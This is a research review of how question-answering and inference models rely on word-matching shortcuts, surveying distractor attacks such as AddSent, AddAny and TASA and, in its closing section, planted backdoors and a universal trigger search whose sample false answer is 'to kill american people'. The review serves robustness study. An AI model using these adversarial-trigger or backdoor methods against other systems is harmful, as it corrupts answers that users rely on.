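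Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of shortcut questions makes it harder for a model to learn to recognise paraphrases. But the total number of training questions stayed the same, so at 90% shortcuts a model saw only about 630 hard ones. It may have done worse simply because it had fewer hard questions to learn from. Training a model on those 630 questions alone would help to separate the two explanations.

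The course of training gives better evidence of how shortcuts take hold. Early on, scores on shortcut questions rose much faster than scores on hard ones. BiDAF's shortcut score climbed within the first 300 training steps, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. What happened afterwards depended on the mixture:

- With 10% shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24, as the hard score rose above 60.
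- With 90%, the shortcut score stayed at about 85 while the hard score hardly moved over the next 800 steps.

A model probably keeps relying on word matching because each training update is based on the average error. When this shortcut already gives the right answer to nine questions in ten, the few remaining mistakes have little effect on that average.

Shortcuts were also easier to learn. On the first dataset, BERT-base needed about 250 steps to reach an F1 of 90 on its training questions when they all had shortcuts, and 350 when they were all hard. The researchers also disabled parts of the model's last layer to simulate a smaller model. It could reach an F1 of 91 on shortcut questions with 96 working units, but needed 384 for hard ones.

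### Which shortcuts models prefer

Lai and colleagues compared shortcuts with harder reading, while *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) compared shortcuts with one another. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base only on questions that several shortcuts could all solve, then tested them on questions where just one of these shortcuts worked.

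For extractive answering, the models learned to look in the first sentence of the passage more readily than they learned to choose the sentence that best matched the question or pick the only entity of the right type. They also used the other two shortcuts, since they scored better when one of those was available than when no shortcut was.

Early in fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the models favoured options that shared words with the passage and question. Later, they came to prefer options containing particular words. In RACE, a dataset of English exam questions, the strongest such cue was "and". Attackers who plant backdoors create this kind of link between a word and an answer deliberately, but here it was accidental. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the models can already compare words before fine-tuning, but need hundreds of training steps to learn that a word like "and"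 happens to go with right answers in one dataset.

To measure how easy each shortcut was to learn, the researchers trained a model on a small portion of the data and recorded how well it predicted the answers in the next portion. They then retrained it with that portion included and repeated the process. The total cost of the predictions, in bits, is

*L* = Σ −log₂ *p*(right answer)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer before training on it. A model that quickly finds a rule has a low total. For BERT-base on Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, the total was 6,280 bits when only the first-sentence shortcut worked. It was 11,760 bits for entity type and 12,240 for word matching. The order was not universal, as RoBERTa-base found word matching slightly easier than position on SQuAD.

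One remedy is to add training questions on which the shortcut fails. Shinoda and colleagues found that such questions had to make up 70% of BERT-base's training set before it did equally well on questions where the first-sentence shortcut works and questions where it fails. For lexical overlap in multiple-choice questions, the figure was 90%. For word matching and entity type in SQuAD, a gap remained at almost every proportion of such questions. That gap may be partly due to difficulty, because a question worded much like the passage could be easier even for a careful reader.

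*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found that models can come to rely less on shared words without any change to their training data. The study used natural language inference (NLI) pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", where the words match but the first sentence doesn't entail the second. After one pass through its training data, RoBERTa-base got 9.7% of these pairs right. After six passes it got 76.8%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model, got 92.4%. Most of this improvement didn't show on an ordinary test, where accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 87.1% with longer training and to 89.3% with the larger model.

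The results for reading comprehension were less impressive. Bandel and colleagues wrote 365 questions that share many words with their passages. Only about half of the questions can be answered from the passage. One passage says that Chrysler stopped making full-sized luxury cars at the end of the 1981 model year, and an unanswerable question asks what vehicle category the company changed to in 1977. After six passes, ELECTRA-large rejected 72.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 54.6% for ELECTRA-base. Both models recognised about 91% of the answerable ones. Going from one pass to six made almost no difference on this test, though the researchers saw larger gaps partway through the first pass.

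### Shortcuts shared between datasets

Researchers often test whether a model has learned something general by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. This reveals reliance on shortcuts only if the shortcuts fail on the second dataset. Štefánik and colleagues ranked their ten SQuAD-trained models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, then compared these rankings with a ranking by average reliance on the five shortcuts.

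They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Test used to rank the models | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's ordinary test | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.09 means that the two rankings agree on about 55% of pairs of models, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A τ of 0.70 means they agree on about 85%. With only ten models, the differences among the top four rows could easily be due to chance, but the low score for Natural Questions is less likely to be.

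Answer length complicates the comparison because it contributes most to the average drop and affects people too. T5-large ranked first on Natural Questions even though its average drop was higher than ELECTRA-large's (4.7% against 3.6%). Most of that difference came from answer length, and T5-large relied on closeness less than any other model. The broader finding still holds for closeness alone, with a τ of 0.29 for Natural Questions and 0.81 for SQuAD.

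A new dataset may not reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut if the same shortcut works on that dataset. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on shortcuts in SQuAD. Training on Natural Questions produced about the same average drop as training on SQuAD itself (3.2%), while training on TriviaQA or SearchQA produced drops of 15.3% and 16.2%. TriviaQA was therefore one of the worst datasets for training a model to avoid shortcuts, although it was the best for ranking models by their reliance on them.

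A method designed to remove a shortcut can also appear to work when it doesn't. Mikula and colleagues trained BERT-base with a technique meant to make it less confident on questions it could answer using closeness. Its F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but its measured reliance on closeness also rose, by 1.1 points.

### Removing the nouns

Another test removes words that a reader needs and checks whether the model still answers correctly. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) uses this test on natural language inference (NLI) rather than question answering, so the models don't have to find an answer in a passage. The study is useful here because it covers recent language models and tests another explanation for correct answers, that the models had seen the test items in training.

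Removing the nouns from the premise "The committee dismissed the director" and the hypothesis "The committee did not dismiss the director" leaves "The dismissed the" and "The did not dismiss the". A reader can no longer tell who dismissed whom, or whether both sentences concern the same people. But "not" remains, and in many NLI datasets that word alone makes "contradiction" a good guess. Replacing each noun with a placeholder would remove less information, because it would still show where a participant reappears.

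To compare models with different starting scores, the researchers calculate how much of its above-chance performance a model retains:

*R* = 100 × (*s*_altered − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*)

Here *s*_clean and *s*_altered are accuracy before and after the words are removed, and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. With three labels, *c* is 33.3. If accuracy falls from 90 to 70, the model retains 36.7 of its original 56.7 points above chance, so *R* is about 65. An *R* of 0 means the model does no better than guessing once the words are removed.

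The main comparison is between MNLI and ANLI. For MNLI, crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to match each label, which left many cues in the wording. For ANLI, they wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, which left fewer cues. The table gives accuracy on the original text and *R* after the nouns are removed.

| System | MNLI accuracy | MNLI *R* | ANLI accuracy | ANLI *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
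| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer without reasoning first retain 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference. The two OLMo models, trained on the same data, retain nearly equal amounts on MNLI, although one has more than four times as many parameters as the other.

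Raw accuracy would make some of these models look much worse. When the nouns are missing, a model may give nearly every item the same label, even if its scores still contain useful information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the original MNLI items and 87% of those without nouns.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest. Suppose "neutral" averages −0.5 and "contradiction" −3, and on one item they score −0.7 and −1.5. Without the correction, the model would answer "neutral". But "contradiction" is 1.5 above its average while "neutral" is 0.2 below, so the corrected answer is "contradiction". The correction doesn't require knowing the right answers. It raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* on MNLI from 22 to 49. The scores needed for the correction were not available for Mistral Large 3,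 so its 36, the bottom of the reported range, may be too low.

Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before answering, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. For every other system, the gap between the two was at least 13 points. Grok's ANLI figure is also the highest in the table, which suggests that it could make more use of the remaining text. But one model, tested on 400 items per task without the correction for answer bias, is too little evidence to show that reasoning models in general are exceptions to the pattern.

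### Memorisation or shortcuts

A high *R* might reflect memorisation, because MNLI is old and widely copied, and a language model might recognise an item even with its nouns missing. The fine-tuned RoBERTa result is evidence against memorisation as a general explanation, because that model learned the task from MNLI's separate training items and still retained more than any other system.

The training data for OLMo's predecessor are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched them for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 21% of MNLI's premises, but 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. If familiarity with the text protected a model, its accuracy should have fallen less on ANLI than on MNLI. Across 80 comparisons, accuracy fell on average about as much on items whose premises were found in the data as on the others. However,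 the search would miss reworded copies, and it can't show what data companies used to train the hosted models.

For a more direct test, the researchers built 368 new items. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and had two other language models write most of the hypotheses. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items whose labels agreed. The 368 items comprise 168 in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

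No model could have memorised these items, but the advantage persisted on the new MNLI-style ones. Without nouns, all eight language models retained more on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). This is evidence against memorisation as the explanation for the MNLI results.

The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and other small words that carry many of the cues. The seven models retained less on the MNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the cue-free ones (62–74%). This reversal is strong evidence that the models use shortcuts, because one style being easier overall would not explain why the advantage depends on which words are missing.

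These results are somewhat uncertain because most items had only one human label, the cue-free hypotheses were longer, and a few differences were small (53% against 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The new items also can't rule out that the hosted models had memorised parts of MNLI.

The models could draw inferences from the full meaning without shortcuts, scoring between 93% and 98% on the complete cue-free items. They could also exploit cues when the meaning was damaged. An ordinary MNLI score doesn't show which they were doing.

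In question answering, a third possibility is that the model already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested six models on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset in which each question comes with passages of evidence. When the passages were removed, the five models also tested on MNLI kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, on a measure that ignores any general preference for "yes". A simple classifier that used the wording of the questions did no better on new questions than always giving the most common answer, so cues in the questions are an unlikely explanation. The models probably relied on biomedical knowledge, which is a legitimate way to answer, but a correct answer is then little evidence that a model read the passage.

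### Word overlap inside language models

The tests so far use models' answers to infer word matching. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the models' internal representations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers averaged these lists to get one point for each sentence, then measured the distances between the points for different sentences.

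One of their tests starts with "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." A paraphrase says that the child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon. A lookalike sentence swaps the objects, so that the child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake. A layer passes if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the lookalike:

*d*(original, paraphrase) < min{*d*(original, lookalike), *d*(paraphrase, lookalike)}

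The researchers tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3 on thousands of such groups. Sentences with similar words but different meanings caused errors at every depth. Performance was generally better in later layers than in earlier ones, but it often dipped around the middle of the network. The exact words were also hardest to recover from the representations in those middle layers, so representations that kept less of the wording did not necessarily capture the meaning better.

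Models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning did better. They were almost perfect when the lookalike named a different person or place, but they struggled when it changed a relation or swapped the roles of two objects. Questions about events often depend on such relations and roles.

Word matching can also affect how researchers grade written answers. BERTScore, a widely used measure, compares a model's internal representations of two texts and is supposed to reward similar meaning more than identical wording. Rizwan and colleagues tested it on real one-sentence summaries of news articles and on texts that reused the articles' words without summarising them. In 64% of cases, BERTScore rated the text that wasn't a summary at least as highly as the real summary.

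These distances don't show that a model would answer a question about the child wrongly. Averaging over tokens discards detail that the model can still use, and the information about who holds what may be a small part of the representation that barely affects the overall distance. Testing whether the model uses that information requires asking it what the child is holding.

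## Do answers survive misleading sentences and changed wording?

A model that answers by matching words is likely to give a wrong answer when an added sentence repeats the question's words next to a false answer, or when rewording removes words that the question and the passage share. Neither edit changes the right answer, so researchers can test a model by editing a passage in one of these ways and asking the same question again.

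### Building a distractor sentence

Jia and Liang made distractors for SQuAD with a procedure they called AddSent. One of their example questions is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the right one. The researchers had sorted answers into 26 types and chosen one false answer for each. Here it is "Central Park".
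3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

AddSent tries each approved version at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen approved version.

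The first step keeps the distractor from becoming a second right answer, since a sentence about NBC can't answer a question about ABC. Jia and Liang checked 100 distractors that had fooled a model and found only one that could count as an answer. It could because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

Their best-known example uses a passage about Super Bowl 50, in which Peyton Manning, at 39, became the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl. The passage also says that John Elway held the previous record, having led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" An ensemble of BiDAF models (several trained copies that answer jointly) correctly answered "John Elway". After the researchers added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the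 ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

The added sentence has the wrong number, contest and edition, and 37 isn't an age. But it puts "quarterback" directly before a name. The sentence about Elway doesn't contain that word, so a reader has to use the previous sentence to work out what record he held.

### How far scores fell

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. No model scored above 47. Jia and Liang looked closely at four of the models, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. When one of these went from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time.

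The researchers also gave the passages to people, taking the majority answer of three crowdworkers.

| Passages | Sixteen models, average F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 36.4 | 79.5 |

People lost 13 points on AddSent, mostly for reasons other than the added sentence. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, so a careless mistake on any one of them lowers the score. Only 27.3% of people's new errors came from the added sentence. On AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, people lost about 3 points and the models about 29.

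A second attack, AddAny, adds text that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time, choosing from 20 common words and all the words of the question, and keeping whichever word most lowers the model's expected score. Average F1 on the four models fell to 6.7. When Jia and Liang left the question's words out of the candidates, it fell only to 46.1. Much of AddAny's effect therefore came from using the question's words.

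AddAny's strings are also closely fitted to the model they were built against. Strings built against a single Match-LSTM model cut its F1 to 7.6 but left the other three models between 54 and 61. AddSent's sentences transferred much better, and those chosen to fool the same Match-LSTM model left the other three between 33 and 40. The 7% result therefore shows how far a search aimed at one model can lower that model's score, while AddSent is better evidence of a weakness that the models share.

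The BiDAF ensemble's results on AddSent suggest that it relies on matching words. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. It also remained correct more often on short questions, because a distractor that changes one word of a short question has fewer words in common with it than a distractor made the same way from a long question.

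### Another event, or another name?

Of 100 distractors that fooled the BiDAF ensemble, Jia and Liang found that 75 changed a name from the question, 17 changed a number or date, and 33 replaced a word with its opposite. Some combined several of these changes.

AddSent's program doesn't change verbs, so a typical distractor describes the same kind of event with a different participant or date. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". The added sentence describes a different event because a different country is acting, but a model can reject it just by comparing the two names, without knowing what curbing corruption involves.

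The Jeff Dean sentence differs more from the original, because wearing a jersey number is not the same as being a certain age. Replacing a word with its opposite can also change what a sentence is about, as when "domestic" distribution becomes "foreign". But AddSent mostly tests whether a model connects an answer to the right people, places and dates. It is a poor test of whether a model can tell one kind of event from another, such as a dismissal from a resignation.

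### Retraining on distractors

If models fail because they have never seen a distractor, training on some should help. Jia and Liang generated an uncorrected distractor for every SQuAD training question and retrained BiDAF on both the original and altered passages. They then tested it on AddSent and on a modified attack that used different false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean", and put the distractor at the start of the passage.

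| Test passages | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified attack | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining BiDAF almost removed the effect of AddSent but gained only five points against the modified attack. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. Because the modified attack changed both the distractor's position and the false answers, we can't tell from the scores which behavior mattered more. A model can do both without comparing the event in the question with the event in the distractor.

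### Weakening the right sentence as well

AddSent leaves the sentence with the right answer unchanged, while *TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) alters that sentence too. They first tested how much BERT depends on words that the answer sentence shares with the question. One passage states that an event was held "at the Moscone Center located in San Francisco", and the question asks in what city the center is located. The researchers cut the sentence to "Was located San Francisco", keeping the answer and the ordinary content words that also occur in the question. Across SQuAD, cutting the answer sentence this way lowered BERT's F1 by 1.8 points from 88.2. Removing only the shared content words lowered it by 16.7 points.

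Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly matches keywords. But the cut also makes the answer easier to find by removing other phrases that BERT might have chosen. The 1.8-point figure therefore probably underestimates how much the rest of the sentence matters.

TASA is short for "twin answer sentences attack". It begins by replacing pronouns with the names they stand for. Then it ranks the shared keywords by how much each one contributes to the right answer:

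*I*(*x*) = *p*(answer | passage) − *p*(answer | passage with *x* masked)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and *x* is a keyword. TASA replaces keywords with synonyms, starting with the most important, and keeps the five versions that lower *p* the most. A separate model discards versions in which the question no longer seems answerable. Finally, TASA adds an altered copy of the original answer sentence to the end of the passage. The copy keeps the keywords but has different names and nouns and a false answer.

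In one passage, the UK parliament heard a claim that a subscription to the broadcaster BSkyB was "often damaging". TASA changed "heard" to "noticed" and added a similar sentence in which the parliament of Bhinmal, a town in India, heard that a subscription was "meticulously ionateing". When asked what the UK parliament had heard, BERT gave the nonsense phrase. As with Kenya and Tanzania, the added sentence had the same event word but a different participant.

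| SQuAD passages | BERT-base, F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 |
| Twin sentence only | 70.9 |
| Synonyms only | 67.7 |
| Both | 50.9 |

SpanBERT-large, a larger model, fell from 94.0 to 65.5 with both edits. TASA usually lowered scores less on long passages. On NewsQA, whose articles are about four times as long as SQuAD's paragraphs, BERT-base fell from 65.6 to 53.5.

Some of these losses come from flaws in the attack. The automatic synonyms can be wrong, as when "in order to" became "in rank to". Human raters found the right answer preserved in only 79% of a sample of TASA's SQuAD passages. If BERT had gone from full marks to zero on the other 21%, that would explain at most 21 of the 37 points it lost. The true share is probably smaller, because the raters also rejected 14% of passages from a rival attack that only adds a sentence to the original text.

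### "No answer" as another shortcut

SQuAD 2.0 extends SQuAD 1.1 with unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable. To reject one, a model has to notice a small mismatch between the question and the passage. A reader rejects a distractor the same way, so training on these questions might protect a model from distractors. Tran, Do and colleagues tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) by fine-tuning three models on each version of SQuAD, then adding distractors much like AddSent's to the passages of answerable questions.

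| Training | BERT, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 | SpanBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.4 → 63.8 | 91.5 → 70.5 | 91.5 → 68.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 85.8 → 58.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer | 88.5 → 69.6 | 91.4 → 75.1 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 changed the kind of mistake the models made, though at first glance they didn't help. After RoBERTa was trained on the original SQuAD, the distractor changed its answer from right to wrong on 24.5% of questions. After training on SQuAD 2.0, that happened on only 8.0%, but RoBERTa switched from the right answer to "no answer" on another 20.5%. When the researchers removed the "no answer" option, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost 15 to 19 points instead of 23 to 27.

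So these models had become better at rejecting the false answer, but not at returning to the right one. Tran and colleagues suspected that the models found the sentence most like the question and used only that sentence to determine whether an answer existed. To test this, they added a sentence that repeats the question but puts "not" before an adjective. For example, one question asks what choice "is typically left independent", and the answer is "encoding". The added sentence says that "base64 choice is typically left not independent".

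This sentence plainly doesn't answer the question, and the original answer is still in the passage. Yet F1 fell by 57 to 61 points for the three SQuAD 2.0 models, which went from the right answer to "no answer" on 38% to 45% of questions. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2024) describes the models as returning an empty answer at any sign of contradiction between the added sentence and the question. This rule works well on SQuAD 2.0, where a near match that contradicts the question usually means there is no answer. A model that doesn't answer "Jeff Dean" may therefore be using another shortcut, and hasn't necessarily recognized that the passage still reports what Elway did.

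Tran and Kretchmar trace this behavior to an assumption built into the datasets, that each question has either one answer or none. If that is true, a model doesn't need to keep reading after it finds a contradiction. They gave about a fifth of the answerable training questions a second, synthetic answer. They also changed the training formula, which had treated "no answer" as if it were a phrase at the very start of the input. Averaged over the same three types of model and both attacks, the drop in F1 shrank from 40.7 points to 13.2, and the researchers attribute the improvement to the second answers. The new training lowered average F1 on ordinary answerable questions from 83.3 to 78.4 but raised it on unanswerable ones from 76.1 to 81.1.

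### Questions written by linguists

A person who knows a model's weaknesses can often write questions that fool it, without changing the passage. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, describe how a team of linguists and computer scientists entered a contest to write such questions. Each team wrote 100 questions that people could answer from a short passage but that an extractive model might get wrong. Before experts had checked the questions, the model got 62% of this team's questions wrong, the highest error rate in the contest.

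One passage describes the moves of the Opry, a radio show with a live audience. The show went to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted the Opry on June 13, *1935*. The model answered "Dixie Tabernacle", the venue next to "June 13" in the passage. The passage doesn't give the show's location on the date in the question, so a reader has to infer that the show stayed at the Hillsboro Theatre until its next move. The question tests event understanding better than most of AddSent's distractors do, because the answer depends on what a move changes and for how long.

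Other questions were hard to parse. One reads like a question about whom the musician Buddy Holly approached about a flight, but its last word makes it a question about who called that person. The model answered "Dion", the man Holly approached, instead of "Holly". The team also tried questions with no sensible answer. Given a passage about the Texas colonizer Stephen Austin and a question about the Golden Globe awards, the model named Austin as the best actor of 1997, the same answer the entity-type shortcut would produce.

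Kovatchev and colleagues tried out their methods beforehand, skipped passages that looked unpromising and spent five to ten minutes on each of the others, so the 62% does not estimate how often the model fails on ordinary questions. They report that the model handled most types of question impressively well in the preliminary trials, and that only a few methods fooled it more than half the time. They also expect the harder constructions to slow people down, but they collected no human answers to measure by how much.

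### Edits that people really make

In practice, models are given revised texts more often than sentences about Champ Bowl XXXIV, which they seldom see. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages with versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the new text. They tested 42 models and applied the method to nine datasets.

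The edits had little effect on SQuAD scores. Sixteen fine-tuned models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and between 0.4% and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. Most edits don't affect the part of a passage that matters for a question. In a sample of cases where a model failed only after the edit, the answer sentence was unchanged for 34.5% of the answerable questions, compared with 71.5% in cases where every model still answered correctly.

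Annotators judged that a reader could still find the right answer in 86% of 210 edited passages that had caused model failures. In the other 14%, the edit had spoiled the question, so those passages were not fair tests.

To see whether language models make the same mistakes, Wu and colleagues built two challenge sets from passages on which the fine-tuned models had failed. They counted a language model's answer as right if it contained a reference answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the first set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the second. The score of Google's smaller Gemma 7B fell from 82.1% to 68.4% on the first. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models make these errors too. The evidence is weak for GPT-4o, because its losses of five to seven points are smaller than the share of spoiled questions the annotators found in the earlier sample. If the challenge sets contain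 a similar share, GPT-4o may have made few real mistakes.

Thirteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters had larger losses on the remaining seven datasets. The average relative drop was 3.9% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 22.2% on DROP. DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic, so an editor who adds an event to a passage can change the right answer. The old answer, such as "3", may still appear in the text and pass the filter. The annotators checked only SQuAD passages, so it is unknown how much of the drop on DROP comes from outdated answers.

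Wu and colleagues also retrained six of the fine-tuned models on passages with natural edits. These are the results for four of them on the first challenge set:

| Model | F1 on original text, before → after retraining | F1 on edited text, before → after retraining | Relative loss from edits, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-base | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 | 32.4% → 18.2% |
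| BERT-large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 | 16.1% → 15.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 11.9% → 12.2% |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 | 15.2% → 11.2% |

The relative loss can mislead. BERT-large, for example, became slightly more "robust" by this measure while scoring worse on both edited and unedited text. DeBERTa-large gained three points on edited text and lost little on unedited text. All six models improved on the edited text of the second challenge set, by 1 to 5 points. Part of any such gain would be expected even if the models read no better, because the sets consist of passages on which the models had failed before retraining, and a newly trained copy won't repeat every mistake.

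Training on artificial edits, such as swapped characters or replaced words, also helped against natural ones, and sometimes helped more. This is more encouraging than BiDAF's result because training on one kind of edit improved the models' performance on another.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Wikipedia's editors change words, structure and content together. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes to words and structure separately in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite questions from several benchmarks, including 1,000 from SQuAD along with their passages, and tested 23 language models on the results. In one version, Llama replaced words with synonyms but kept the answer phrase in each SQuAD passage unchanged. In the other, it made a grammatical change chosen by a program, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one.

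The table shows how many points each model lost. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many school and university subjects.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, synonyms | MMLU accuracy, structure | SQuAD F1, synonyms | SQuAD F1, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.3 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
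| Average of all 23 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract knowledge of language. The large MMLU losses are doubtful evidence for this, because some of the synonyms change what a question tests. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", was changed to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the established name of Maslow's theory, so even a psychology student might hesitate over the new one. Larger models lost more on MMLU, which fits this explanation, because replacing a term can only hurt a model that knows the original.

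SQuAD is a better test of reading, because the answer is in the passage and its wording stays the same. On SQuAD, synonyms lowered scores by only 0.7 points more than changes of structure did, and larger models tended to lose less from both. These losses of two or three points are also far smaller than those distractors caused in BERT and related models. That comparison involves different models as well as different edits, so it doesn't show that GPT-5-mini would resist a distractor.

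*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives some independent support for the idea that word choice matters more than structure. It compares the probabilities that models such as BERT and GPT-2 assign to different versions of a sentence. Scores for active and passive versions, such as "The author finished the novel" and "The novel was finished by the author", had correlations between 0.79 and 0.93. For sentences with synonymous words, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56. But a rare word can lower a sentence's probability even if the model hasn't misunderstood the event.

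Strict scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on the same questions with twelve differently worded instructions. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual automatic scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the twelve versions fell from 28 points to half a point.

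Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and not the passages, so their result doesn't carry over directly to synonyms in SQuAD. But token F1 is a similarly strict measure, and Kostić and colleagues also used a score that gives credit for answers with similar meaning. GPT-5-mini lost 1.6 points from synonyms on that score, compared with 3.5 on token F1. Strict scoring doesn't explain all the effects of rewording, though. When people graded a sample of answers for Hua and colleagues, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some of the twelve instructions and incorrectly under others.

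## What do trigger phrases and planted backdoors reveal?

A trigger phrase stays the same for every passage and question, whereas a distractor sentence has to fit a particular question. If one trigger phrase changes a model's answers on many inputs, the model is probably applying the same rule to all of them.

A phrase found by searching an untampered model exposes a rule that the model learned from ordinary data. An experimenter who plants a backdoor already knows the rule and can measure how hard it is to detect from normal scores. The two are easy to confuse because an odd phrase leads to a wrong answer in both cases, but only the first is direct evidence about untampered models.

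### A phrase that answers "why" questions

Wallace and colleagues picked one false answer for each type of SQuAD question. For "why" questions, which mostly ask about causes, it was "to kill american people". An automated search then chose the words around the false answer, looking for the string *t* that minimises

E [ *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*t*; *x*)) ]

Here *x* is a passage with its question, *ỹ* is the false answer, and *f*(*t*; *x*) is the model's output once the string *t* has been added to the passage. The loss *L* is small when the model gives the false answer a high probability. E is the average over many inputs, so the search favours a string that works on most passages over one that works perfectly on a few.

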